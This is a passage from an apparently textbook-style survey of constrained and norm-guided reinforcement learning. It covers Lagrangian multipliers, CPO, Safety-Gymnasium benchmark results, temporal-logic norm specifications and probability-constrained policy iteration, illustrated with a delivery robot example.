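If rewards and violations have the same discount factor, the two expected sums merge into one:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big] + \lambda d.$$

The last term of the Lagrangian doesn't depend on the policy, so for a fixed $\lambda$, maximising the Lagrangian means solving an ordinary MDP with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, and the standard algorithms apply. In PPO, for example, the only change is to replace the advantage estimate with the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the violation-cost advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a relatively small change to the code, and calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

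Primal-dual methods alternate between two updates. The agent improves its policy for the current reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. It then measures the violation cost of the new policy and changes the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V_c^\pi(\mu) - d)\big).$$

The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

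### Why the right price loses nothing

Let $v(d)$ be the highest return a policy can achieve within the violation limit $d$. For any nonnegative multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least $v(d)$, because the penalty term never reduces a feasible policy's Lagrangian below its return. If the maximum equals $v(d)$ for some multiplier, the problem has no duality gap.

In a finite CMDP such a price exists because return and violation cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. Averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives the occupancy measure of a third, whose return and cost lie halfway between theirs. The curve of $v(d)$ against $d$ therefore never sags between two of its points. Through any point of such a curve runs a straight line that no policy lies above. If $\lambda^*$ is the slope of the line at $d$, every policy satisfies

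$$V^\pi(\mu) \le v(d) + \lambda^*\big(V_c^\pi(\mu) - d\big),$$

which rearranges to $L(\pi,\lambda^*) \le v(d)$.

The line could be arbitrarily steep at the left end of the curve, where the limit is only just achievable. A strictly feasible policy $\bar\pi$, whose cost is below the limit by some margin $\zeta$, rules this out. Inserting $\bar\pi$ into the inequality gives

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{v(d) - V^{\bar\pi}(\mu)}{\zeta}.$$

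Finite linear programs have no duality gap even without such a margin, but the margin limits the range of multipliers the algorithm has to search. In the basic version of the robot example with $d = 0.2$, always taking the road leaves a margin of 0.2. The return can't exceed 10, so $\lambda^*$ is at most $(10-9)/0.2 = 5$. In the blocked-road variant with a limit of 0.1, the margin is only 0.01 and the bound rises to 100. With a limit of 0.05, no policy is feasible, and the multiplier would rise forever.

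*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) extends the result to a general class of policies and shows that it holds approximately for parametrised policies, such as neural networks, if they are flexible enough. A duality gap can exist if the agent has to meet the limit across a range of possible transition probabilities, because its worst-case return and cost are no longer linear in a single occupancy measure. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is zero only when the range contains a single value.

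### A multiplier that never settles

In the basic version, a robot that cuts through the garden with probability $p$ has the Lagrangian

$$9 + p - \lambda(p - 0.2) = 9 + 0.2\lambda + (1-\lambda)p.$$

The robot's best response is to cut every time if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never if it is above 1. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.6, and the robot finds its best response in every round. In the first round it cuts, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.8, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.48. Two more rounds of cutting raise $\lambda$ to 0.96 and then to 1.44. The robot then takes the road, its cost is 0.2 below the limit, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.12 per round, reaching 0.96 after four rounds. The robot cuts again, $\lambda$ returns to 1.44, and the cycle repeats.

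The policy never settles, but the robot cuts in one round out of five, which is the optimal frequency. This happens because each round changes the multiplier by 0.6 times the excess over the limit, so the total excess always equals $\lambda/0.6$. The multiplier never exceeds 1.44, so the total excess never exceeds 2.4 violations, and the average excess per round shrinks towards 0. In the first 100 rounds, the robot cuts in 22.

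A smaller step size makes the multiplier swing less, but not the policy. With a step size of 0.06, the multiplier ends up between 0.996 and 1.044, while the robot still switches between always cutting and never cutting. The robot also cuts in the first 21 rounds instead of the first three, because the multiplier takes longer to reach 1.

At $\lambda = 1$ the two actions tie. Every value of $p$ gives a Lagrangian of 9.2, the optimal value, but only $p = 0.2$ earns that return while meeting the limit. The optimal multiplier therefore does not determine the policy. The same happens whenever the optimal policy has to randomise, because mixing two actions maximises the Lagrangian only if they are equally good at that multiplier.

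*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) remarks that, without a duality gap, a constrained problem seems no harder than an ordinary one, apart from finding the multiplier. This leaves out the tie between cutting and taking the road. The paper's approach makes the multiplier part of the state. A delivery robot using this approach would keep updating $\lambda$ while at work, cutting when $\lambda$ is below 1 and taking the road otherwise. The cycle between the two would then be intended, and the robot would meet the limit on average over its trips.

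### Getting a single policy

The oldest remedy is to keep all the policies from training and draw one at random. After 100 rounds, the robot's mixture cuts with probability 0.22. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this method requires storing every intermediate policy and meets the violation limit only on average over the draw. Averaging the multipliers instead doesn't work, because their average over one cycle is 1.2, and the best response to 1.2 is to always take the road, which is feasible but loses 0.2 of return.

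Regularisation removes the tie. It adds to the return a small number $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. The robot's best response then changes smoothly with the price:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and the same step size of 0.6, the probability of cutting in successive rounds is 1.00, 0.99, 0.61, 0.12, 0.18, 0.198 and 0.200. The multiplier settles at about 1.14. A smaller $\tau$ keeps the solution of a larger problem closer to the true optimum, but it makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier. At $\tau = 0.01$, a step size of 0.6 would bring the oscillation back, so the designer would need one below 0.125.

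This trade-off affects the theoretical guarantees for the last policy of a training run, its "last iterate". Lu and colleagues bound the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of both the best return and the limit. The bound grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, if the algorithm solves the regularised problem almost exactly after each change of the multiplier. It grows like $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ if the algorithm takes only one policy step per change, provided the initial policy is close to the best response to the initial multiplier. Reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold multiplies the bound by about 100 in the first case and about 3,200 in the second.

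Most earlier guarantees of this kind depend on the assumption that every state has some chance of being the starting state, which is false for a robot that always starts at the depot. Lu and colleagues don't need that assumption. However, their faster rates rely on a second regulariser, which pulls the multiplier towards 0 and leaves a small violation. With a regulariser strength of 0.01, the robot would settle about 0.011 above the limit. They tested the method on small problems, including one with a single decision between two actions, where a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating and theirs did not. They leave large control tasks to future work.

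Another way to break the tie is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty, with weight $\rho$, for exceeding the limit. The robot's best response near the limit becomes $p = 0.2 + (1-\lambda)/\rho$, which equals 0.2 at the correct multiplier, $\lambda = 1$. But the penalty depends on the expected total cost rather than on individual steps, so the problem in each round is no longer an ordinary MDP. A policy-gradient method can still handle it by using $\lambda + \rho\,(V_c^\pi(\mu) - d)$ as the multiplier whenever that number is positive.

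*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that the augmented Lagrangian oscillated less than the standard one and reached the safety threshold much faster. The quadratic term did not increase training time in the paper's comparison. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the augmented Lagrangian with a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state, and claims high returns within the limits on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark.

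Practical algorithms also oscillate because a neural network changes gradually, which the robot example leaves out. By the time the network's violation cost falls to the limit, the multiplier has already risen too far. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the usual update to integral control in engineering, which responds only to the accumulated error. It adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in violation cost before it exceeds the limit. In a policy-gradient method, the proportional term has the same effect as the quadratic penalty. These terms damp the swings of a policy that changes gradually, but they can't help a learner that jumps to its best response in every round, because such a robot always cuts or never does.

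*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the unknown influences on the cost and compensates for them. Its method includes both the usual update and the version by Stooke and colleagues as special cases, and the paper reports less oscillation in simulation. Nobody has yet shown that this improvement carries over to physical robots.

### Constrained policy optimisation

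*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a method meant to keep every policy during training close to the limit, not just the last one. CPO computes a new multiplier for each update instead of adjusting the old one.

It starts from an exact formula for the change in violation cost when policy $\pi'$ replaces $\pi$:

$$V_c^{\pi'}(\mu) - V_c^{\pi}(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi'}(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_c^\pi(s,a).$$

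Here $\rho^{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$. The cost advantage $A_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the extra violation cost of taking $a$ in $s$ compared with following the old policy. The agent has data only from the old policy, so CPO uses $\rho^\pi$ in place of $\rho^{\pi'}$. It models the return the same way.

This local model can be badly wrong if the new policy visits different states. Suppose a robot takes a certain lane with probability 0.1 and, once there, enters a garden with probability 0.1, so its violation probability is 0.01. If both probabilities rise to 0.4, the violation probability rises to 0.16. Ignoring discounting, the local model predicts only 0.07, because it still uses the old policy's frequency of visiting the lane. With a limit of 0.1, CPO would accept the change and exceed the limit.

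The method therefore allows only small changes. Each update consists of these steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its violation cost and its advantages for reward and cost.
2. Define a trust region of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. This divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ.
3. Find the policy in the trust region with the highest predicted return whose predicted violation cost is within the limit. For a neural network, CPO approximates the return and cost by linear functions of the network's weights, and the divergence by a quadratic one.
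4. If no policy in the trust region meets the predicted limit, ignore the reward and take a recovery step that only lowers the cost.
5. Shorten the step until the estimates from the sampled data satisfy the constraints.

Suppose the trust region lets the robot change its probability of cutting by at most 0.06 per update. A robot that starts at 0.05 moves to 0.11, then 0.17, then the limit of 0.20, where it stays. A robot that starts at 0.50 can't reach the limit in one update, so it takes recovery steps to 0.44, 0.38, 0.32 and 0.26 before an ordinary update takes it to 0.20. The tie at $\lambda = 1$ doesn't cause a problem, because the limit itself stops the robot at 0.20.

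Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy obtained by solving the local problem exactly satisfies

$$V_c^{\pi_{k+1}}(\mu) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound shows that a small enough trust region keeps the violation small, but at practical settings it guarantees little. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If $\epsilon_c$ is 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, although the discounted cost can't exceed 100 when each violation costs 1. The theorem also doesn't cover recovery steps or errors from sampling.

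In experiments, CPO worked better than its bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples without touching bombs, with 5 or 10 random seeds per task. CPO moved the constrained cost almost directly to the limit. A primal-dual method with the same trust region often over- or under-corrected. In one task, its cost rose sharply around iteration 350, when a four-legged robot learned to run and the multiplier did not adapt quickly enough. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could substantially reduce their return. As a deliberate precaution, the constrained cost in most tasks also included the predicted risk of becoming unsafe soon.

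*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) criticises CPO because approximation errors require extra recovery steps, which may not always work well. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's local problem.

### Evidence from Safety-Gymnasium

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of setting the multiplier for PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four tasks, a simple robot has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a simulated walking or running body has to move forward as fast as it can under a speed limit. Each configuration had 10 random seeds and 35 million training steps per seed. The table shows results for the ordinary gradient update and for a PID update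 like the one proposed by Stooke and colleagues. It gives averages over the seeds, with the standard deviation of the cost.

| Task | Cost limit | Gradient: return | Gradient: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 42.4 | 9.6 ± 2.4 | 41.3 | 4.1 ± 4.0 |
| Circle | 25 | 41.8 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 46.1 | 23.4 ± 6.6 |
| Goal | 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 22.3 | 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| Goal | 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 24.7 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
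| Button | 10 | 0.5 | 7.8 ± 1.5 | 3.8 | 15.6 ± 4.3 |
| Button | 25 | 5.6 | 26.7 ± 2.3 | 5.4 | 24.9 ± 8.4 |
| Push | 10 | 0.6 | 8.9 ± 3.7 | 2.0 | 10.7 ± 2.3 |
| Push | 25 | 4.4 | 25.4 ± 2.4 | 5.5 | 20.4 ± 3.3 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,683 | 24.5 ± 6.2 | 1,444 | 26.6 ± 15.7 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,683 | 358 ± 35 | 1,713 | 347 ± 45 |
| Walker | 25 | 3,128 | 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,132 | 29.8 ± 12.7 |
| Walker | 400 | 3,400 | 382 ± 59 | 4,089 | 418 ± 25 |
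| Half-cheetah | 25 | 2,746 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 2,965 | 16.8 ± 28.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 400 | 2,940 | 315 ± 191 | 3,366 | 387 ± 62 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,387 | 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332 | 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 2,727 | 323 ± 163 | 2,204 | 377 ± 132 |

The gradient update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings and exceeded it by at most 11% in the other four. The PID update stayed within the limit in only 9 settings, and its cost was 27.5 in the Goal task with a limit of 10. This is weak evidence against damping in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of coefficients for the PID update, with the derivative term switched off.

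Meeting the violation limit could greatly reduce the return. In the Goal task, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the return under the gradient update from 22.8 to 6.6. In the Button and Push tasks, a policy that met the limit of 10 achieved almost no return.

An average cost within the limit is also a poor guide to the cost of a single training run. For the half-cheetah with a limit of 25, the PID update had an average cost of 16.8 and a standard deviation of 28.3, so at least one of the ten runs must have exceeded the limit. This variation matters to a company that trains one robot, because it gets only one run. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

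Spoor and colleagues also trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and chose the best one for each limit. The chosen policies still exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 settings. In the Circle task with a limit of 25, the cost was only 4.75. They attribute some deviations to the smoothing of their curves, though near-ties between policies could also cause them.

The runs with fixed multipliers show how the return depends on the cost. In the Hopper task, this curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. In theory, the curve can't become steeper as the cost rises, because mixing a low-cost policy with a high-cost one would do better than the policies on the flat stretch. The shape must therefore come from imperfect learning or noise. This shape also matters for the method, because no fixed multiplier makes a policy on the flat stretch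 the best choice.

All these figures are averages over the last 5% of training, so they describe the final policies and exclude every violation in the first 33 million steps.

### How much data a limit requires

Theoretical work on sample complexity asks how many observed transitions an algorithm needs before it can return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. Even without constraints, the number must be at least of the order of

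$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 1,000 state-action pairs, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, that is about a billion transitions, leaving aside constant factors.

Many algorithms for CMDPs also allow the final policy to exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) removes this excess by training with a tightened limit. If the learned policy may miss its target by up to 0.05, the delivery robot can train with a limit of 0.15 and still meet the real limit of 0.2. The stricter target lowers its return by 0.05. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^5$ for the best earlier algorithm with zero violation. Reducing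 the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many samples instead of 100,000 times.

Tightening works only if some policy can meet the stricter limit. In the blocked-road variant with a limit of 0.1, the margin is 0.01, so the designer has to estimate costs to within less than 0.01 before any tightening is safe. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) proves bounds on the number of samples needed for both small and zero violation, including in large problems where a limited number of features describes the rewards and transitions. It is still an open question how many samples zero violation requires in such problems.

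"Zero violation" here refers only to the policy the algorithm returns. Both results assume a generative model, a simulator that lets the algorithm try any action in any state. A robot without a simulator has to learn in the real garden. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) addresses this online setting with a primal-dual method that re-estimates the CMDP and its multiplier as data come in.

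*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) bounds the violations during learning. After each episode, the algorithm solves a linear program for an estimated model in which rarely tried actions have higher rewards and lower costs than those estimated from the data. This optimism makes the agent explore. A delivery robot, for example, treats an untried route through a garden as harmless until it has driven there often enough to estimate the harm. With high probability, the average excess over the limit after $k$ episodes shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. This guarantee holds whenever learning stops, but the total excess can still grow, doubling when the number of episodes quadruples.

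That average also lets cautious episodes make up for violations in others. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls a total that allows this the soft violation and contrasts it with the hard violation, which adds up only the excesses. The robot that cuts in one round out of five has a soft violation of 0 over each cycle, because the 0.2 left unused in each of the other four rounds cancels the excess of 0.8. Its hard violation grows by 0.8 per cycle, or 160 over 1,000 rounds. An algorithm whose hard violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes avoids this pattern, but it may still exceed the limit in early episodes. To avoid violations from the first episode, the designer needs some prior knowledge, such as the conservative model behind a shield.

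## Norms that depend on history, and the probability of keeping them

Suppose the delivery robot works all day, returning to the depot for a new parcel after each delivery, and a further norm requires it to notify the owner of any garden it crosses before making the next delivery. The robot can do this at the depot by choosing "notify", which takes one step and earns no reward. Two robots can then be at the depot with identical parcels, but one may leave while the other must first notify the owner of a garden it crossed. A set of permitted actions based on location cannot express this difference. A violation cost attached to "deliver" cannot express it either, because the same delivery breaks the norm in one case and not in the other.

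A designer can fix this by adding the relevant history to the state, as with the battery charge. This could be done by hand for one norm, but for many norms it is easier to write each one as a formula and use an algorithm to determine what history the robot has to store.

### Describing violations in temporal logic

The formulas refer to the labels of a labelled MDP. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan attach labels to state-action pairs, so $L(s,a)$ is the set of facts that hold when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the robot example, "cut" has the labels *garden* and *delivery* because it takes the robot through the garden and to the customer in one step. "Deliver" has only *delivery*, "notify" has *notice*, and "road" and "return" have no labels. Each run produces a sequence of label sets.

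Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes such sequences. It adds a few operators to the usual "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$):

- $\bigcirc\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at the next step;
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$: $\psi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that;
- $\Diamond\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step;
- $\Box\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.

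LTL applies to infinite sequences. Its variant LTLf applies to finite ones, such as a working day.

Neufeld and colleagues point out that no formula in either logic faithfully represents an obligation. A formula describes what happens in a run, whereas an obligation concerns what ought to happen and remains in force when the agent violates it. They therefore use violation specifications, which are formulas that become true when the agent violates a norm. In the table, $\beta$ is the condition that triggers the norm and $\delta$ is a deadline.

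| Norm | Example | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation $O(\alpha \mid \beta)$ | When it is dark, keep the lights on | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$ |
| Maintenance obligation: after $\beta$, keep $\alpha$ true until $\delta$ | After entering a school zone, drive at walking pace until leaving it | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\delta\,\mathsf{U}\,\neg\alpha))$ |
| Achievement obligation: after $\beta$, make $\alpha$ true before $\delta$ | After damaging a fence, report it before the shift ends | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\delta))$ |
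| Permission $P(\neg\alpha \mid \beta_1 \wedge \beta_2)$, an exception to $O(\alpha \mid \beta_1)$ | Robots carrying urgent medicine may cross private gardens | $\Diamond(\neg\alpha \wedge \beta_1 \wedge \beta_2)$ |

The notification norm is an achievement obligation, but the standard form needs one change. "Cut" completes a delivery in the same step in which it crosses the garden, so the deadline would arrive together with the trigger and every crossing would count as a failure to notify. Adding "next" starts the clock one step later:

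$$\Diamond\big(\textit{garden} \wedge \bigcirc(\neg\textit{notice}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{delivery})\big).$$

This formula becomes true only when the robot makes a later delivery, so a robot that owes a notification and never delivers again does not violate the norm. If the robot should notify the owner by evening even without another delivery, the designer has to add the end of the shift as a second deadline.

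The last row of the table is an exception specification, which becomes true when the agent uses a permission. The designer subtracts its count from the count of violations, so a robot that crosses a garden while carrying urgent medicine has a total of zero. The designer could also write the exception into the prohibition, but a separate formula is easier to switch on and off. Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. They forbade it to take wood from trees, and after 15 steps added a permission to do so while it had no wood. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and obeyed the prohibition from then on.

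If the agent is instead rewarded for complying, it could prolong its run just to keep collecting the reward, because a conditional norm is trivially easy to comply with when nothing has triggered it. Penalizing violations avoids this if the penalties are large enough (see "Penalties for violations and priorities among norms").

### Duties that arise from violations

The notification norm is also a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it comes into force when the robot breaks the prohibition on entering private gardens. Such norms are common. People who damage something ought to pay for it, and drivers who hit another car ought to stop.

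Norms about what to do after breaking another norm cause trouble for any method that treats norms as conditions a run must meet in full. In the blocked-road variant, a robot in state B has to go through the garden. If the condition is that the robot never enters a garden and always notifies the owner when it does, the run fails equally whether or not the robot notifies the owner, because the probability of satisfying the condition is zero in both cases. Removing forbidden actions doesn't help either, since it leaves the robot with no available action at B.

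Counting violations solves the problem. A robot that crosses a garden and notifies has one violation, and a robot that crosses and stays silent has two once it makes its next delivery. The method can therefore rank the first above the second, even though neither complies fully. A robot also gains nothing by breaking the prohibition in order to fulfil the duty to notify, because a robot that stays out of gardens has no violations.

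Neufeld and colleagues tested a norm of this kind with the merchant. It had to avoid dangerous areas, where bandits attack, and if attacked there, it had to negotiate by giving up its goods. The reward function penalised it for unloading goods anywhere except at the market. A simulation setting forced the merchant through one dangerous area on its way to the market. After 5,000 training episodes, it gave up its goods in that area and avoided a second one further on. The test covered only one small environment, but the agent behaved there as a contrary-to-duty norm requires, keeping the primary norm where it could and otherwise keeping the secondary one.

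### The product MDP

An algorithm can translate every LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them according to the labels of each step. The automaton for the notification norm needs three states, "clear", "owing" and "violated", and starts in "clear".

| Current state | Step with *garden* | Step with *delivery* but not *garden* | Step with *notice* | Any other step |
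|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | owing | clear | clear | clear |
| owing | violated | violated | clear | owing |

The first column of steps leads from "owing" to "violated" because every crossing in the example also completes a delivery.

The product MDP has as its states all pairs $(s,q)$ of an original state $s$ and an automaton state $q$. The actions and rewards stay the same. If $u(q, L(s,a))$ is the automaton state that follows $q$ after a step with labels $L(s,a)$, the transition probabilities are

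$$P'\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = u(q,L(s,a)),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and a step has a violation cost of 1 if it takes the automaton into "violated". With several norms, each has its own automaton, and a state of the product lists the original state and the state of every automaton.

The depot now corresponds to two relevant states, (D, clear) and (D, owing), and the methods of the earlier sections apply to each separately. At (D, owing), "cut" violates the norm. "Road" does not, but it leads to (R, owing), where the only action is a delivery that violates the norm. The deletion procedure used to construct a shield therefore removes both "cut" and "road" at (D, owing), so the robot has to notify.

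An optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original problem, even compared with policies that use the whole history. The automaton has a fixed starting state and the labels determine every transition, so the history determines the current automaton state. A robot in the original environment can therefore follow any policy for the product by updating the automaton and looking up the action for the current pair of environment and automaton states. Conversely, any policy that depends on the original history also works in the product. Matching policies give every run the same probability, rewards and violation costs, so the best achievable results are equal. Because rewards and costs in the product depend only on the current state and action, the results for ordinary MDPs and CMDPs guarantee an optimal stationary policy there, which the robot can use in the original environment.

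If the prohibition on gardens is dropped, the robot may cross a garden as long as it notifies the owner, and memory lets it achieve a higher value while obeying this norm. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that repeats "cut", "return" and "notify" forever has a value of $10/(1-0.9^3) \approx 36.9$ at the depot. One that repeats "road", "deliver" and "return" has a value of $9/(1-0.9^3) \approx 33.2$. A robot without memory has to treat every visit to the depot alike. If it ever cuts, it will sometimes leave without notifying the owner, so the best it can do without risking a violation is to take the road every time. Ignoring the norm would give a value of $10/(1-0.9^2) \approx 52.6$.

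### Repeated violations and the number of states

A formula of the form $\Diamond\varphi$ stays true once it has become true, so an ordinary automaton would remain in the "violated" state for the rest of the run. The robot would then either be penalized at every later step or have no further reason to comply. Neufeld and colleagues penalize the step that would enter "violated" but send the automaton to a different state. It returns to its initial state for punctual and achievement obligations, and stays in its current state for maintenance obligations, because a robot that speeds in a school zone is still in the zone afterwards.

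For the notification norm, the first of these rules counts too few violations. If a robot cuts through a garden on every trip and never notifies anyone, it violates the norm on the second trip. The reset then puts the automaton in "clear", although the robot has just crossed a garden again. The third crossing is therefore treated as a first one, and only every second trip counts as a violation. The reset also cancels the duty to notify the owner from the first trip once the deadline has passed. Sending the automaton back to "owing", as for a maintenance obligation, fixes both problems, because every further delivery then counts as a violation until the robot notifies the owner.

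The size of the product limits how many norms a designer can track in this way. If automaton $i$ has $n_i$ states, the product has up to

$$|S| \times n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_N$$

states. Ten norms with three automaton states each multiply the state space by up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. A thousand locations become 59 million states. The reset reduces this somewhat, since no automaton ever enters "violated" and only two of its three states occur, but $2^{10}$ is still 1,024. Many of the remaining combinations may also be impossible, and an algorithm can skip them.

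A single complicated norm can also be a problem, because in the worst case the size of the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Neufeld and colleagues consider this manageable for most norms, because the size depends mainly on the number of temporal operators and how deeply they are nested, and everyday norms need few.

### Requiring compliance with a given probability

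A designer can require that the robot keep a norm throughout a run with probability at least $\lambda$, instead of limiting the number of violations. The limit of 0.2 in the budget-keeping shield example corresponds to $\lambda = 0.8$.

The threshold needs to specify the period it covers. In the blocked-road variant, a robot that always takes the road and makes ten trips stays out of the garden on all of them with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so a threshold of 0.9 per day is much stricter than a threshold of 0.9 per trip. If the robot works forever, any fixed nonzero risk per trip reduces the probability of never entering a garden to zero. The requirement also stops constraining the robot after the first violation. A robot that has entered a garden on its first trip of the day can enter one on each of the other nine without lowering the probability of a day without violations.

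Makarova and Abbas state such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The formula $P_{\ge\lambda}(\Phi\,\mathsf{U}\,\Psi)$ holds in a state if, with probability at least $\lambda$, an agent starting there reaches a $\Psi$-state and passes only through $\Phi$-states on the way. For example, a formula can require that, with probability at least 0.5, the agent reaches the goal while avoiding a pit. They concede that a number such as 0.5 may look arbitrary, but in engineering it often comes from a study of how frequently the system's components fail.

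Their algorithm looks for the deterministic policy with the highest return among those that satisfy the formula at the initial state. It requires the transition probabilities, and it is a variant of policy iteration:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula. One way to find it is to maximise the probability of success and ignore the reward.
2. Go through the states one at a time. For each state $s$, compute the value of the current policy and the probability $x_{s'}$ of success from every state $s'$ under that policy.
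3. For each action $a$ in $s$, compute the probability of success after taking $a$ once, $Y(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x_{s'}$.
4. Keep the actions with $Y(s,a) \ge \lambda$. If success is impossible from $s$, keep all of them.
5. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value if that is an improvement. In the version with exploration, pick a random remaining action with probability $\varepsilon$ instead, and accept the chosen action even if it lowers the value.
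6. Stop when a full pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on an MDP with four states and another with six, which models a robot in a grid with obstacles. Both are small enough for a computer to find the true optimum by trying every policy. The table shows the results without exploration.

| MDP | Requirement | Best possible value | Result without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
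| Four states | Reach a target with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| Four states | Reach a target and avoid another state, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| Six states | Reach a target with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |
| Six states | Reach a goal and avoid the hazard, at least 0.85 | 168.42 | a local optimum |

On the larger MDP, the algorithm stopped at policies that no single change could improve. In the third row, the result was only a third of the best possible value. Exploration helped, for example in one run on the last task, where the algorithm accepted a change that lowered the value from 149.71 to 149.53 and went on to reach the optimum of 168.42. But even at the best exploration level tested, $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it found the global optimum of that task in only 42 of 100 runs. At that rate, five independent runs would have about a 93% chance of finding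 it at least once, which is acceptable for six states. Makarova and Abbas say that relying on exploration to find the optimum eventually is little better than brute force.

### Does the algorithm keep its policies feasible?

The paper's theorem states that, without exploration, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal feasible policy. The proof relies on step 4. Every action that passes the test is supposed to preserve feasibility, so a policy that starts feasible stays feasible.

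A small example, not from the paper, shows that this is not so. A robot has to deliver a fragile parcel intact with probability at least 0.8. On the first leg, where the robot has no choice, the parcel breaks with probability 0.2. If the parcel survives, the robot arrives at a junction, $s_1$. The safe route from there always delivers the parcel intact, for a reward of 10. The fast route delivers it intact with probability 0.8, for a reward of 15, and otherwise breaks it, for no reward.

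The initial policy takes the safe route and succeeds with probability $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, so it is feasible. When the algorithm gets to the junction, it finds that the fast route has $Y(s_1, \text{fast}) = 0.8$, which passes the test. The fast route also has the higher expected reward, 12 against 10, so the algorithm switches to it. From the start, the robot now succeeds with probability only

$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64.$$

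The next pass doesn't fix the problem. At the start, the robot's only action has a success probability of 0.64, which fails the test, but the robot has to take it anyway. At the junction, the fast route still passes the test.

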